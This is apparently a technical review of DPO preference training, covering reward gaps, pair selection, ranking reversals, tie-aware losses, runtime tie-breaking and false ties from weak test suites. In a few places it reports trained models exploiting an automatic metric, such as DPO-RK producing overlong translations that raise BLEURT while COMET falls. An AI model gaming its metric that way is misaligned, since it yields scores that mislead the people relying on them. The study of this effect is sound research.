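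The bound for ML-RDPO removes a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Large differences in reward are hard to estimate from comparisons alone, because an output that is better by 5 wins 99.3% of the time and one that is better by 6 wins 99.8%. Telling these apart takes many comparisons, whereas a rating gives the difference directly.

These proofs assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with finite rewards, which isn't true of a deterministic test suite. ML-RDPO also assumes that, given the pair, the order and the rating gap are independent measurements. With an automatic check, both come from the same score, so the order adds no information beyond the gap. The guarantees therefore apply more naturally to a dataset in which people choose the better output and a program rates both outputs.

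#### Results on chat models

Viano and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, using its GPT-4 ratings, and tested each on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. RDPO did best in three of the six comparisons, ML-RDPO in two and RPO in one. Methods that used only which response was rated higher, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, did worse, as did one that used only the ratings. The experiments did not include ODPO, so they don't show whether the raw gap works better than its logarithm on this kind of data.

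The team also swapped the two ratings in 10% or 30% of the pairs. With $\beta_1$ at 1/40, where RDPO relies heavily on the ratings, its performance dropped quickly. With $\beta_1$ at 1/10, it hardly changed. ML-RDPO still beat DPO when only half of the pairs had ratings, which could be useful when a check is too slow to run on every output.

### Which pairs to keep

A team can also use the gap to choose pairs, without changing the loss. Pairing the best output with the worst gives the widest gap, and several projects described above did this or discarded pairs with close scores. But choosing the best output also raises the quality of the preferred responses, and this, rather than the wider gap, could be why it works.

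Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tried to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the preferred response's quality. They scored responses to chat requests with a reward model and built datasets with different combinations of the two. They then used DPO to train an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset. The table gives averages over three runs. Before DPO, the model scored 12.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and 76.8 on GSM8K.

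| Average score of preferred responses | Average score gap | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 | 81.2 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 | 81.3 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 | 80.5 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 | 80.8 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 | 80.5 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 | 78.0 |

In the first four rows, widening the gap while keeping the same preferred responses added 1.4 and 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and nothing on GSM8K. Better preferred responses made a much larger difference. The first and fifth rows have about the same gap, but the AlpacaEval 2 score is 8.7 points higher with the better responses.

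Pan, Cai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Khaki and colleagues, in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. This fits their own results, since both pairings use the best response as the preferred one.

The implications for pass-or-fail checks are less clear. Every passing program gets the same score, so the check can't be used to choose the best one as the preferred output, and only the choice of failing program affects the gap. The closest evidence comes from PLUM, where programs that did not run were usually less useful as dispreferred outputs than programs that ran but failed tests, so the widest gap was usually not the best choice.

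#### Selecting pairs that another model finds hard

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend small gaps, but they measure the gap in DPO's implicit reward rather than in the outputs' scores. They computed this gap for every pair using a Llama 3 model already trained with a form of DPO and the version from before that training. They then trained a different model on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. The table shows that model's AlpacaEval 2 scores for four datasets.

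| Dataset | Smallest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat a random 10% of the data by about one point on all four datasets, and they matched or beat the full datasets. On Skywork, however, a random 10% also beat the full dataset, so part of the gain there came from training on less data.

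Their explanation is that DPO gives more weight to pairs with small margins. This is true of the model whose margins they measured, but the model they trained started as a copy of its own reference, so all its pairs began with a margin of 0 and the same weight. The selection can still help if the same pairs are hard for both models, but the gradient formula doesn't guarantee that it will.

The selection also keeps pairs with negative margins, where the first model scores the rejected output higher than the preferred one. These pairs are probably hard cases worth learning if a reliable test suite assigned the labels, but many may be mislabelled if a noisy verifier did.

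There is some evidence against using this selection for reasoning tasks. Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs. For three of the four datasets, these models did worse on the reasoning part of a standard test than models trained on random pairs. On Skywork, accuracy was 83.5% after training on the full dataset, 63.4% with a random tenth and 61.4% with the selected tenth.

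#### Learning from two weak outputs

Geng and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two paired responses can be enough to improve a model, even when SFT on the same weak responses would make it worse. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred response and a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the dispreferred one.

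This seems to conflict with the view of Pan, Cai and colleagues that the quality of preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve. But a formula in their own paper shows how a model could exceed that limit. If the preferred and dispreferred outputs are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy with the lowest DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

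Suppose 40% of the preferred outputs, 20% of the dispreferred outputs and 30% of the reference model's outputs are correct. Correct outputs are then twice as common among the preferred outputs as among the dispreferred ones, while incorrect outputs are only 0.75 times as common. With a beta of 1, the best policy is correct 53% of the time, more often than the preferred outputs are. With a beta of 0.1, it is correct 99.99% of the time.

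Real training won't get that far, because the formula assumes unlimited data and a policy that can represent any distribution. Training also amplifies every consistent difference between the two sides. If the preferred outputs are usually longer, the model will learn to write longer outputs.

Experiments by Pan, Cai and colleagues show both effects. When they paired low-quality responses with the worst ones on UltraFeedback, the AlpacaEval 2 score still rose from 12.7 to 25.8. On the Open Assistant 2 dataset, the same pairing raised it only to 15.2 and lowered accuracy on an instruction-following test from 74.3% to 66.5%.

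#### Do these studies measure the same gap?

| Work | How it measures the gap |
|---|---|
| ODPO | Difference in scores from a classifier or from people |
| RDPO and ML-RDPO | Difference in GPT-4 ratings |
| Pan, Cai and colleagues | Difference in scores from a reward model |
| Qi and colleagues | Reward margin under a different trained model |
| Geng and colleagues | Difference between the models that wrote the outputs |

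A pair of outputs can have a large score gap but a small reward margin. A program may fail all ten tests because it returns a string instead of a number, and a model may barely distinguish it from the correct version. Another program may fail only the test with an empty list, a mistake the model has already learned to avoid, which gives a small score gap and a large margin. Choosing pairs with large score gaps is therefore compatible with choosing, among those, the ones with small margins, though none of these studies tested that combination.

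Researchers disagree about whether to favour pairs with large reward margins. Pre-DPO, described in the previous section, initially gives more weight to these pairs, which a first DPO run learned well. Qi and colleagues discard them. Both methods have reported gains on chat benchmarks, but no experiment compares them on the same data.

### When pair counts reverse a ranking

Even with correct labels, the number of pairs of each kind can make DPO favour a worse output. Gopalan and colleagues show this with three possible outputs, which have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to

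$$\text{best}: e^{-\theta},\qquad \text{middle}: e^{\theta},\qquad \text{worst}: 1$$

The policy can't make both the best and middle outputs more likely, because increasing $\theta$ favours the middle output and decreasing it favours the best. If most of the data compare the middle output with the worst, training increases $\theta$ to get those comparisons right, and the best output becomes less likely.

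The table shows the policy that minimises DPO loss when beta is 1 and each output is preferred over another as often as the Bradley-Terry model predicts from their rewards.

| Comparisons | Best (%) | Middle (%) | Worst (%) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 | 33 | 33 | 2.00 |
| 100 of each kind | 48 | 21 | 31 | 2.17 |
| 1,000 of middle against worst, 100 of each other kind | 21 | 47 | 32 | 1.90 |

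In the last row, the best output has become the least likely, and the average reward is lower than before training. More data in the same proportions would not help. A worse output has gained probability at the expense of a better one, which differs from likelihood displacement, where both outputs of a pair can lose probability.

Even if the check always picks the better output, the ranking reverses when the number of middle-worst comparisons exceeds the number of best-worst comparisons plus twice the number of best-middle comparisons. Best-middle comparisons count twice because a change in $\theta$ moves the best and middle outputs in opposite directions.

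A test suite can easily produce such counts. Suppose a model writes 16 programs, of which one passes all ten tests, seven pass nine and eight pass none. Using every pair with different scores gives 56 comparisons of nine tests against zero, eight of ten against zero and seven of ten against nine. If each group behaved like one output in the example, 56 would far exceed the threshold of 22, and training would favour the programs that fail one test over the one that passes all ten.

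Discarding pairs with small gaps would make this worse, because it would remove the seven comparisons that show the difference between nearly right and right programs. ODPO's offsets would not help either, because they give those seven pairs the least weight. Pairing only the best program with one of the worst would avoid the reversal in this case.

A real language model has billions of parameters, so it can usually raise the probability of two good outputs at once. But it has far fewer parameters than there are possible outputs, and Gopalan and colleagues argue that some such conflicts are unavoidable. Their example proves that a reversal can happen, but it doesn't show that reversals are common.

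Their proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each output in the data, so that the loss can account for differences the policy can't express. A penalty keeps these numbers from replacing changes that the policy could make itself. AuxDPO scored 52.0% on MMLU-Pro, and DPO scored 46.6%. When the team trained on UltraFeedback instead, the scores were 39.3% and 27.1%. These comparisons use the same data for both methods and don't vary the pair counts, so they show that AuxDPO helps but not that it does so by preventing reversals.

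## Ties: what to do with outputs that score the same

DPO trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output, and equal scores don't show which output is which. A team can discard tied outputs, train on them with a loss that allows for ties, or use a second score to separate them. The right choice depends on why the scores are equal. For example, two programs can tie because both are correct, or because one is faulty and the tests miss the fault.

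### How often pass-or-fail checks tie

If each output passes with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all $k$ outputs for a problem get the same result is

$$p^k+(1-p)^k$$

A problem whose outputs all score the same yields no pair. The table shows how likely this is at several pass rates. The formula is symmetric, so a pass rate of 10% gives the same figures as 90%.

| Pass rate | 2 samples (%) | 8 samples (%) | 32 samples (%) |
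|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.8 | under 0.1 |
| 70% | 58 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 90% | 82 | 43 | 3 |
| 95% | 91 | 66 | 19 |
| 99% | 98 | 92 | 72 |

Losing the easiest and hardest problems can change the training mix a lot. Suppose a set of 1,000 problems has 400 that the model solves 99% of the time, 300 that it solves half the time and 300 that it solves 1% of the time. With eight samples each, about 31, 298 and 23 yield a pair. The problems it solves half the time make up 30% of the original set but 85% of the problems left for training. Each of the other 648 problems takes as much compute to sample and test but yields no pair.

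Ties are also common within the problems that remain. If four of eight programs pass, 12 of the 28 possible pairs are ties, and if seven pass, 21 are ties.

Giving programs partial credit for passing some of the tests can still leave many of them tied. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) scored programs for APPS problems by the share of hidden tests they passed. Every problem allowed at least three different scores, and the median problem allowed 11. But when Qwen3 4B Instruct wrote eight programs per problem, the programs received three or more different scores on only 17.8% of the problems. Most programs presumably passed every test or failed in the same way.

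### What ties do to plain DPO

Developers of large models usually discard ties. According to Chen, Yang and colleagues, the Llama 3 team dropped pairs of similar responses, and the Qwen2 team paired only the best response with the worst. CodeDPO also filtered out programs with close scores.

To test the effect of keeping ties in the training data, Chen and colleagues built two kinds of pair from the 32 translations sampled for each Chinese sentence. A clear pair had the highest and lowest BLEURT scores. A tied pair had the two different translations whose scores were closest, with the slightly higher one labelled as preferred. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter translation model on the clear pairs alone and on both kinds together.

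Adding ties kept the model much closer to the reference. At a beta of 0.5, the KL divergence fell from 51 to 15, while BLEURT barely changed, from 66.5 to 66.4. But when each method used its best beta, leaving out the run that exploited BLEURT, DPO reached 67.1 on clear pairs and 66.6 with ties.

At a beta of 0.1, the ties prevented the long, repetitive translations described in the first section. The output was only 16% longer than the reference translations, and the COMET score was 80.0 instead of 70.2.

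The team repeated the comparison on two other tasks. On French-to-English translation, with about 800 pairs of each kind, ties made almost no difference to the best BLEURT score. On summaries of Reddit posts, the best win rate against human-written summaries fell from 71.5% to 69.5% with ties. The test had only 256 summaries, so a two-point difference could easily be due to chance, but DPO with ties also did worse in most of the other settings.

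The ideal-margin formula helps explain why ties keep the model close to the reference model. If two outputs are equally good, each should win half the comparisons, so $g=1/2$ and the ideal margin is zero, as for CodeDPO's random pairs. The trained model should then keep the reference model's odds between the two outputs. In the translation data, the ideal margin was zero for half of the pairs.

Plain DPO treats a tied pair like any other. At a margin of zero, it gives the pair a weight of 0.5 and pushes towards whichever output is labelled "preferred". Since these labels follow no consistent difference in quality, the pushes from different tied pairs conflict. In the run that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, the margins on tied pairs hardly grew and the loss on them rose. Margins on clear pairs grew much less than they did without ties. The gradient weights stayed high, so the tied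 pairs kept disturbing training.

In the summary experiment, the team checked whether the labels on tied pairs were arbitrary by swapping the preferred and dispreferred summaries in every tied pair and training again. The win rate was 60.9% with the swapped labels and 58.6% with the original ones, so the direction of the labels made little difference.

### Two models of comparison that allow ties

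The Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Chen and colleagues replaced it with two older extensions that do.

The first comes from Rao and Kupper (1967). One way to read the Bradley-Terry model is that a judge sees the reward margin $m$ plus some random noise, and picks the first output if the total is above zero. If the noise has a logistic distribution, the chance of this is $\sigma(m)$. Rao and Kupper added a threshold $\alpha$ for differences too small to notice. The first output wins only if the total is above $\alpha$, and the second only if it is below $-\alpha$. Anything in between is a tie:

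$$P(\text{win})=\sigma(m-\alpha),\qquad P(\text{loss})=\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

$$P(\text{tie})=(e^{2\alpha}-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $\log 3$, about 1.1. When two outputs are evenly matched, $m$ is 0 and each wins with probability $\sigma(-\log 3)=1/4$, so the probability of a tie is 1/2.

The second extension comes from Davidson (1970), who wanted to keep the Bradley-Terry odds of a win against a loss, $e^m$. The Rao-Kupper model changes these odds. At a margin of 2, they are about 16 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. Davidson made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of winning and losing, so the three outcomes have the proportions

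$$\text{win}:\text{tie}:\text{loss}\;=\;e^{m/2}:2\nu:e^{-m/2}$$

With $\nu$ at 1, the value used in the experiments, evenly matched outputs have proportions 1 : 2 : 1 and again tie half the time. The model then gives the same probabilities as a match of two independent Bradley-Terry games, each with half the margin, where one win each counts as a tie.

To train on these models, DPO minimises $-\log P(\text{win})$ for clear pairs and $-\log P(\text{tie})$ for tied ones. Chen and colleagues call the two versions DPO-RK and DPO-D. For a tied pair, the weights on the gradient are

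$$\text{DPO-RK: }\;\sigma(\alpha-m)-\sigma(\alpha+m),\qquad\text{DPO-D: }\;\tfrac12-\sigma(m/2)$$

For tied pairs, both weights are negative when the margin is positive, positive when it is negative, and zero when it is zero. Training therefore moves the margin towards zero and stops changing it once the model prefers neither output. The table gives the weights for clear and tied pairs.

| Reward margin | Clear, DPO | Clear, DPO-RK | Clear, DPO-D | Tied, DPO-RK | Tied, DPO-D |
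|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.08 | −0.98 | −0.42 |

In theory, this treatment of ties suits pass-or-fail checks. The optimal policy in the first section keeps all passing programs in the same proportions as the reference model does, so the margin between any two of them should be exactly zero. The tie terms push the margin towards zero, which plain DPO never requires.

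### What the tie-aware losses achieved

On Chinese-to-English translation, both versions matched DPO's best BLEURT score while moving less than half as far from the reference model. The table shows a strong run for each method.

| Training | Beta | KL divergence | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 0 | 61.6 | 77.9 |
| DPO, clear pairs | 1.2 | 32.0 | 67.1 | 81.3 |
| DPO, clear and tied | 0.4 | 18.2 | 66.6 | 80.4 |
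| DPO-RK, clear and tied | 0.5 | 11.7 | 67.1 | 81.0 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied | 0.8 | 13.3 | 67.1 | 81.1 |

The results for summaries were similar. DPO-RK won 68.0% of comparisons at a KL divergence of 12 from the reference model, while DPO trained on clear pairs won 63.7% at a divergence of 10. DPO-D matched DPO's best win rate of 71.5% at about the same divergence.

The French results are less favourable to DPO-RK than Chen and colleagues suggest. At a beta of 1.2, DPO-RK and plain DPO on clear pairs had the same KL divergence, 11.8, and nearly the same BLEURT score. But DPO-RK's translations were 57% longer than the reference translations, and its COMET score was 84.8, below the untrained model's 85.4. Plain DPO scored 86.5 and wrote translations of about the right length. DPO-RK therefore exploited BLEURT even though it stayed close to the reference model.

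The clearest effect of the tie-aware losses was on pairs the models had not seen. The team measured reward margins on 3,980 new clear pairs and 3,980 new tied pairs. These are the means and standard deviations at a beta of 0.1:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
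| DPO-D, clear and tied | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

After DPO on clear pairs, large positive and negative margins on ties cancel, so their average is close to zero. Under the implicit rewards, a margin of 13 corresponds to a 99.9998% chance that one translation beats another, even though BLEURT rates the two as equal. Adding ties to plain DPO shrinks the margins on both kinds of pair. The tie-aware losses separate clear pairs from ties better, with an average margin on clear pairs that is more than twice the spread of margins on ties, whereas with plain DPO the average is smaller than the spread.

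These experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the ties, because the new models also change the loss on clear pairs. DPO-RK subtracts a constant from the margin, like ODPO with a fixed offset, and DPO-D with $\nu$ at 1 is equivalent to doubling the DPO loss and halving beta. The reported results include no run of either version on clear pairs alone.

A second paper gives some reason to suspect the offset. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024) independently derived the same loss as DPO-RK. They used it to train Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on chat responses, treating equal GPT-4 scores as ties, and report that it beat DPO even when the training data contained no ties. Their data also show how easily ties can turn into false preferences. In a widely used version of the dataset, two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both score 8.5, but one is labelled "preferred".

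Research on ties has had to rely on automatic scores because human judgements that include ties are scarce. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) calls such judgements expensive and slow to collect, and Chen and colleagues note that instructions to human raters often rule ties out. Automatic checks, by contrast, record a tie whenever two scores are equal.

### Ties can remove irrelevant preferences

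A model that strongly prefers one of two equally good outputs may have learned something irrelevant from the pairs whose scores differ. If correct programs in the training data usually have more comments than faulty ones, DPO will teach the model to favour comments, and more data of the same kind won't correct this.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, corrected such habits with plain DPO by adding pairs that differ only in irrelevant features. Either output is equally likely to have the "preferred" label. Averaged over the two possible labels, the gradient weight is

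$$-\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$$

Like the tie-aware losses, this pulls the margin towards zero and has no effect at zero, so the model should learn most from ties with large margins.

They tested this on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct with the artificial task of choosing the better of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined most of a hotel's quality. Good hotels were also better on seven other details, such as the age of the building, in the training data, but worse on them in the test data. To make a tie, they copied the better hotel's profile and replaced those seven details with another hotel's.

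Test accuracy was 74.6% with 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1% with the 500 ties that had the largest margins under a model already trained by DPO. In a second task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis in a response, the accuracies were 59.3% and 68.4%.

Moya and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, who found that ties made plain DPO worse, but the two studies used different kinds of ties. Moya and colleagues built theirs to remove a known bias and measured accuracy where that bias was harmful. Chen and colleagues used pairs of translations with close scores, which made up half of their data.

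The same approach might work for code, though these experiments didn't test it. A team could rename variables or add comments to a passing program, rerun the tests to confirm that it still passes, and use the two versions as a tied pair.

### Ties in mathematics and code

A non-exhaustive search found no experiments with DPO-RK or DPO-D on programs, mathematics or proofs. The closest is GraphDPO, the method in *Beyond Pairs*, which compares outputs only when their scores differ. For each output $y_i$ that beats at least one other, the loss has the same form as in the DPO stage of STAIF:

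$$-\log\frac{e^{\hat r_i}}{e^{\hat r_i}+\sum_{j\text{ worse}}e^{\hat r_j}}$$

where $\hat r$ is the implicit reward and the sum covers only outputs with a lower score. Two correct answers never appear in the same comparison as rivals, so the loss does not directly push either of them down in favour of the other.

Liu and colleagues compared GraphDPO with PRO, which ranks all the outputs from first to last and so has to put tied ones in an arbitrary order. If four of eight answers are correct, PRO contrasts the one it ranks first with the other three correct answers as well as with the wrong ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with eight samples per problem.

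| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 32.8 | 44.2 |
| DPO, one pair per problem | 87.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 |
| GRPO | 85.6 | 84.0 | 68.7 |
| PRO | 88.8 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| GraphDPO | 92.4 | 87.4 | 72.9 |
| GraphDPO with a reference solution | 92.8 | 88.9 | 73.8 |

GraphDPO beat PRO by about four to five points on all three benchmarks, several times the variation between repeated runs. Arbitrary orderings of tied answers therefore seem to be harmful in mathematics and code too. GraphDPO's lead over DPO probably comes from using more of the eight outputs, since DPO also left ties out but used only one pair.

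The starting scores look low. In the experiments by Nikolich and colleagues, a closely related Qwen3 4B model solved 94.0% of GSM8K before any training. Some of the gains here may come from learning to finish an answer or put it in the expected format. But all the methods started from the same models, so the comparison between them still holds.

GraphDPO ignores ties, so a problem on which all eight answers are wrong contributes nothing. The fix in the last row of the table is to add a known correct solution, which beats every wrong answer. This raised the GSM8K score by 3.0 points with two samples per problem but only 0.3 with eight. The tie formula suggests that the gain shrank because larger groups tie less often. At a pass rate of 80%, two samples tie 68% of the time and eight samples 17% of the time. Iterative RPO used human-written solutions for the same purpose.

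### Breaking ties by runtime

When several programs pass every test, they can still be ranked by speed. In *SkelDPO*, Yu and Lyu (2026) had a small model write 300 correct programs for one problem. Most were no more than 1.5 times as fast as the slowest, and a few were up to three times as fast. The difference was larger for removing duplicates from a list, where a program using Python's built-in set took 3 milliseconds and one using nested loops took 27.

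Runtime varies from run to run, so a single measurement could create a false preference. Yu and Lyu ran every program 50 times and divided the standard deviation of its runtimes by their mean. They accepted the measurement if this ratio was below 0.01. Otherwise they measured again, and they excluded programs that kept missing the threshold. They also repeated the procedure in five separate processes. For each problem with at least ten correct programs, they labelled the fastest five efficient and the slowest five inefficient.

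The stability test makes the ranking reliable. If runtimes vary by 1%, the average of 50 independent runs has a standard error of about 0.14%, so even a 1% difference between two programs is clear. But the test may also introduce a bias, because the fastest programs could be the most likely to fail it. If background activity adds a variation of 0.05 milliseconds to every program's runtime, a program that takes 27 milliseconds passes easily, but one that takes 3 milliseconds fails.

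SkelDPO trains on pairs of programs and also on pairs of "skeletons". A skeleton keeps the tokens that the fast programs share, or those that the slow ones share, and replaces the rest with placeholders. Yu and Lyu tested SkelDPO on Mercury, a set of 256 programming tasks. Mercury's speed score compares a program's runtime with those of existing solutions and appears to count a failed program as zero, so dividing the score by the pass rate should give the average speed score of the correct programs.

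| Model | Pass rate before (%) | Pass rate after (%) | Speed of correct programs before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 26.2 | 41.4 | 69 | 71 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 11.7 | 47.7 | 63 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 24.6 | 72.3 | 87 | 72 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 19.5 | 48.4 | 80 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 28.5 | 63.3 | 85 | 71 |

The pass rates rose sharply, but the correct programs became relatively slower for three of the five models. Most of the improvement in the published speed scores therefore came from correctness. The data also included 28,800 pairs of correct and incorrect programs, and 2,880 pairs of fast and slow ones. This slowdown doesn't prove that the training made programs slower, because the models were now solving harder problems. CodeDPO's measurement was more informative because it compared speeds on problems that a model had solved both before and after training.

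Other properties can break ties in the same way. Yin and colleagues built 3,392 pairs by matching the most complex solution to each problem with the least complex. They measured cyclomatic complexity, which is the number of independent paths through the code. The model learns to produce whatever property a team chooses, so it should be one that users want.

### Tied on one score, better on another

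Some tasks have several scores from the start. In *GPDPO*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to call software tools and scored each response for correctness and for the length of its reasoning, with the length score highest at 512 words. They paired two responses if one Pareto-dominated the other, meaning it was at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

| Response | Correctness | Length score |
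|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 0.2 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 |

Response A beats B because they tie on correctness and A has the better length score. A and C don't form a pair, because each is better on one score. Requiring a win on every score would also discard the pair of A and B.

This work uses the pairs in a DPO-style term added to online reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test plain DPO. The term covers only pairs with at least one response that the main method had set aside because its scores conflicted. On 597 questions about tool use, Qwen3 1.7B scored 62.5% without the term. With it, the model scored 65.0% when the rule allowed ties on some scores, 63.5% with the stricter rule, and 61.8% when the team ranked responses by total score.

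The results for the first two rules differ by nine questions, with one run each, so the evidence for allowing ties is weak. The choice of scores also matters, because when two responses are equally correct, this rule ranks the one with more reasoning higher, even if the extra words add nothing.

Pareto dominance is less suitable for comparing programs on correctness and speed. A faulty program may run faster than a correct one because it crashes or skips the difficult part. Neither program then dominates the other, so the rule discards the pair. Ranking by correctness first and using speed only to break ties keeps the pair, with the correct program preferred.

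### Equal, or not tested enough?

A tie on a test suite shows only that the tests found no difference. If a faulty program passes 80% of the tests that someone might write, it will pass all of five independent tests, and so tie with a correct program, 33% of the time. With 20 tests, this falls to about 1%.

*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) shows how many false ties a small test suite can leave. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote many programs per problem, tests removed the ones that failed, and a small ranking model chose one of the rest. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the chosen program was correct.

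| Tests used as a filter | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 84.8 | 71.5 |
| 1 | 14.9 | 86.6 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 15.8 | 88.5 | 78.9 |
| 10 | 16.1 | 89.7 | 85.3 |
| All | 17.7 | 94.1 | 86.2 |

On HumanEval, using the full test suite instead of ten tests added 4.4 points. So for roughly seven of the 164 problems, correct and faulty programs tied on ten tests, and the ranking model chose a faulty one.

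False passes matter most on hard problems. Suppose 1% of a model's programs are faulty but pass anyway. If another 50% are correct, about one passing program in 50 is faulty. If only 1% are correct, half of the passing programs are faulty. So when only one of eight programs for a hard problem passes, the eight don't all tie, but the preferred output may be faulty.

Tie-aware losses carry an extra risk when the tests are weak, because a faulty program can score the same as a correct one. Discarding such a false tie loses some information but doesn't teach the model anything wrong. DPO-RK would train the model to treat the two programs as equally good, weakening any preference for the correct one that it had learned from other pairs. This effect is strongest when the margin is large, so a false tie does more damage the better the model already distinguishes the two programs.

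Running both programs on many new inputs and comparing their outputs can reveal false ties. If each input has only one right answer and the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. This check doesn't require knowing the right answer, but deciding which program to prefer still requires a trusted solution. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially for yes-or-no questions, where two faulty programs will often return the same answer. Wang and colleagues list yes-or-no tasks, ambiguous problems and inaccurate tests as cases where the number of generated tests passed can be an unreliable guide to which program is correct.
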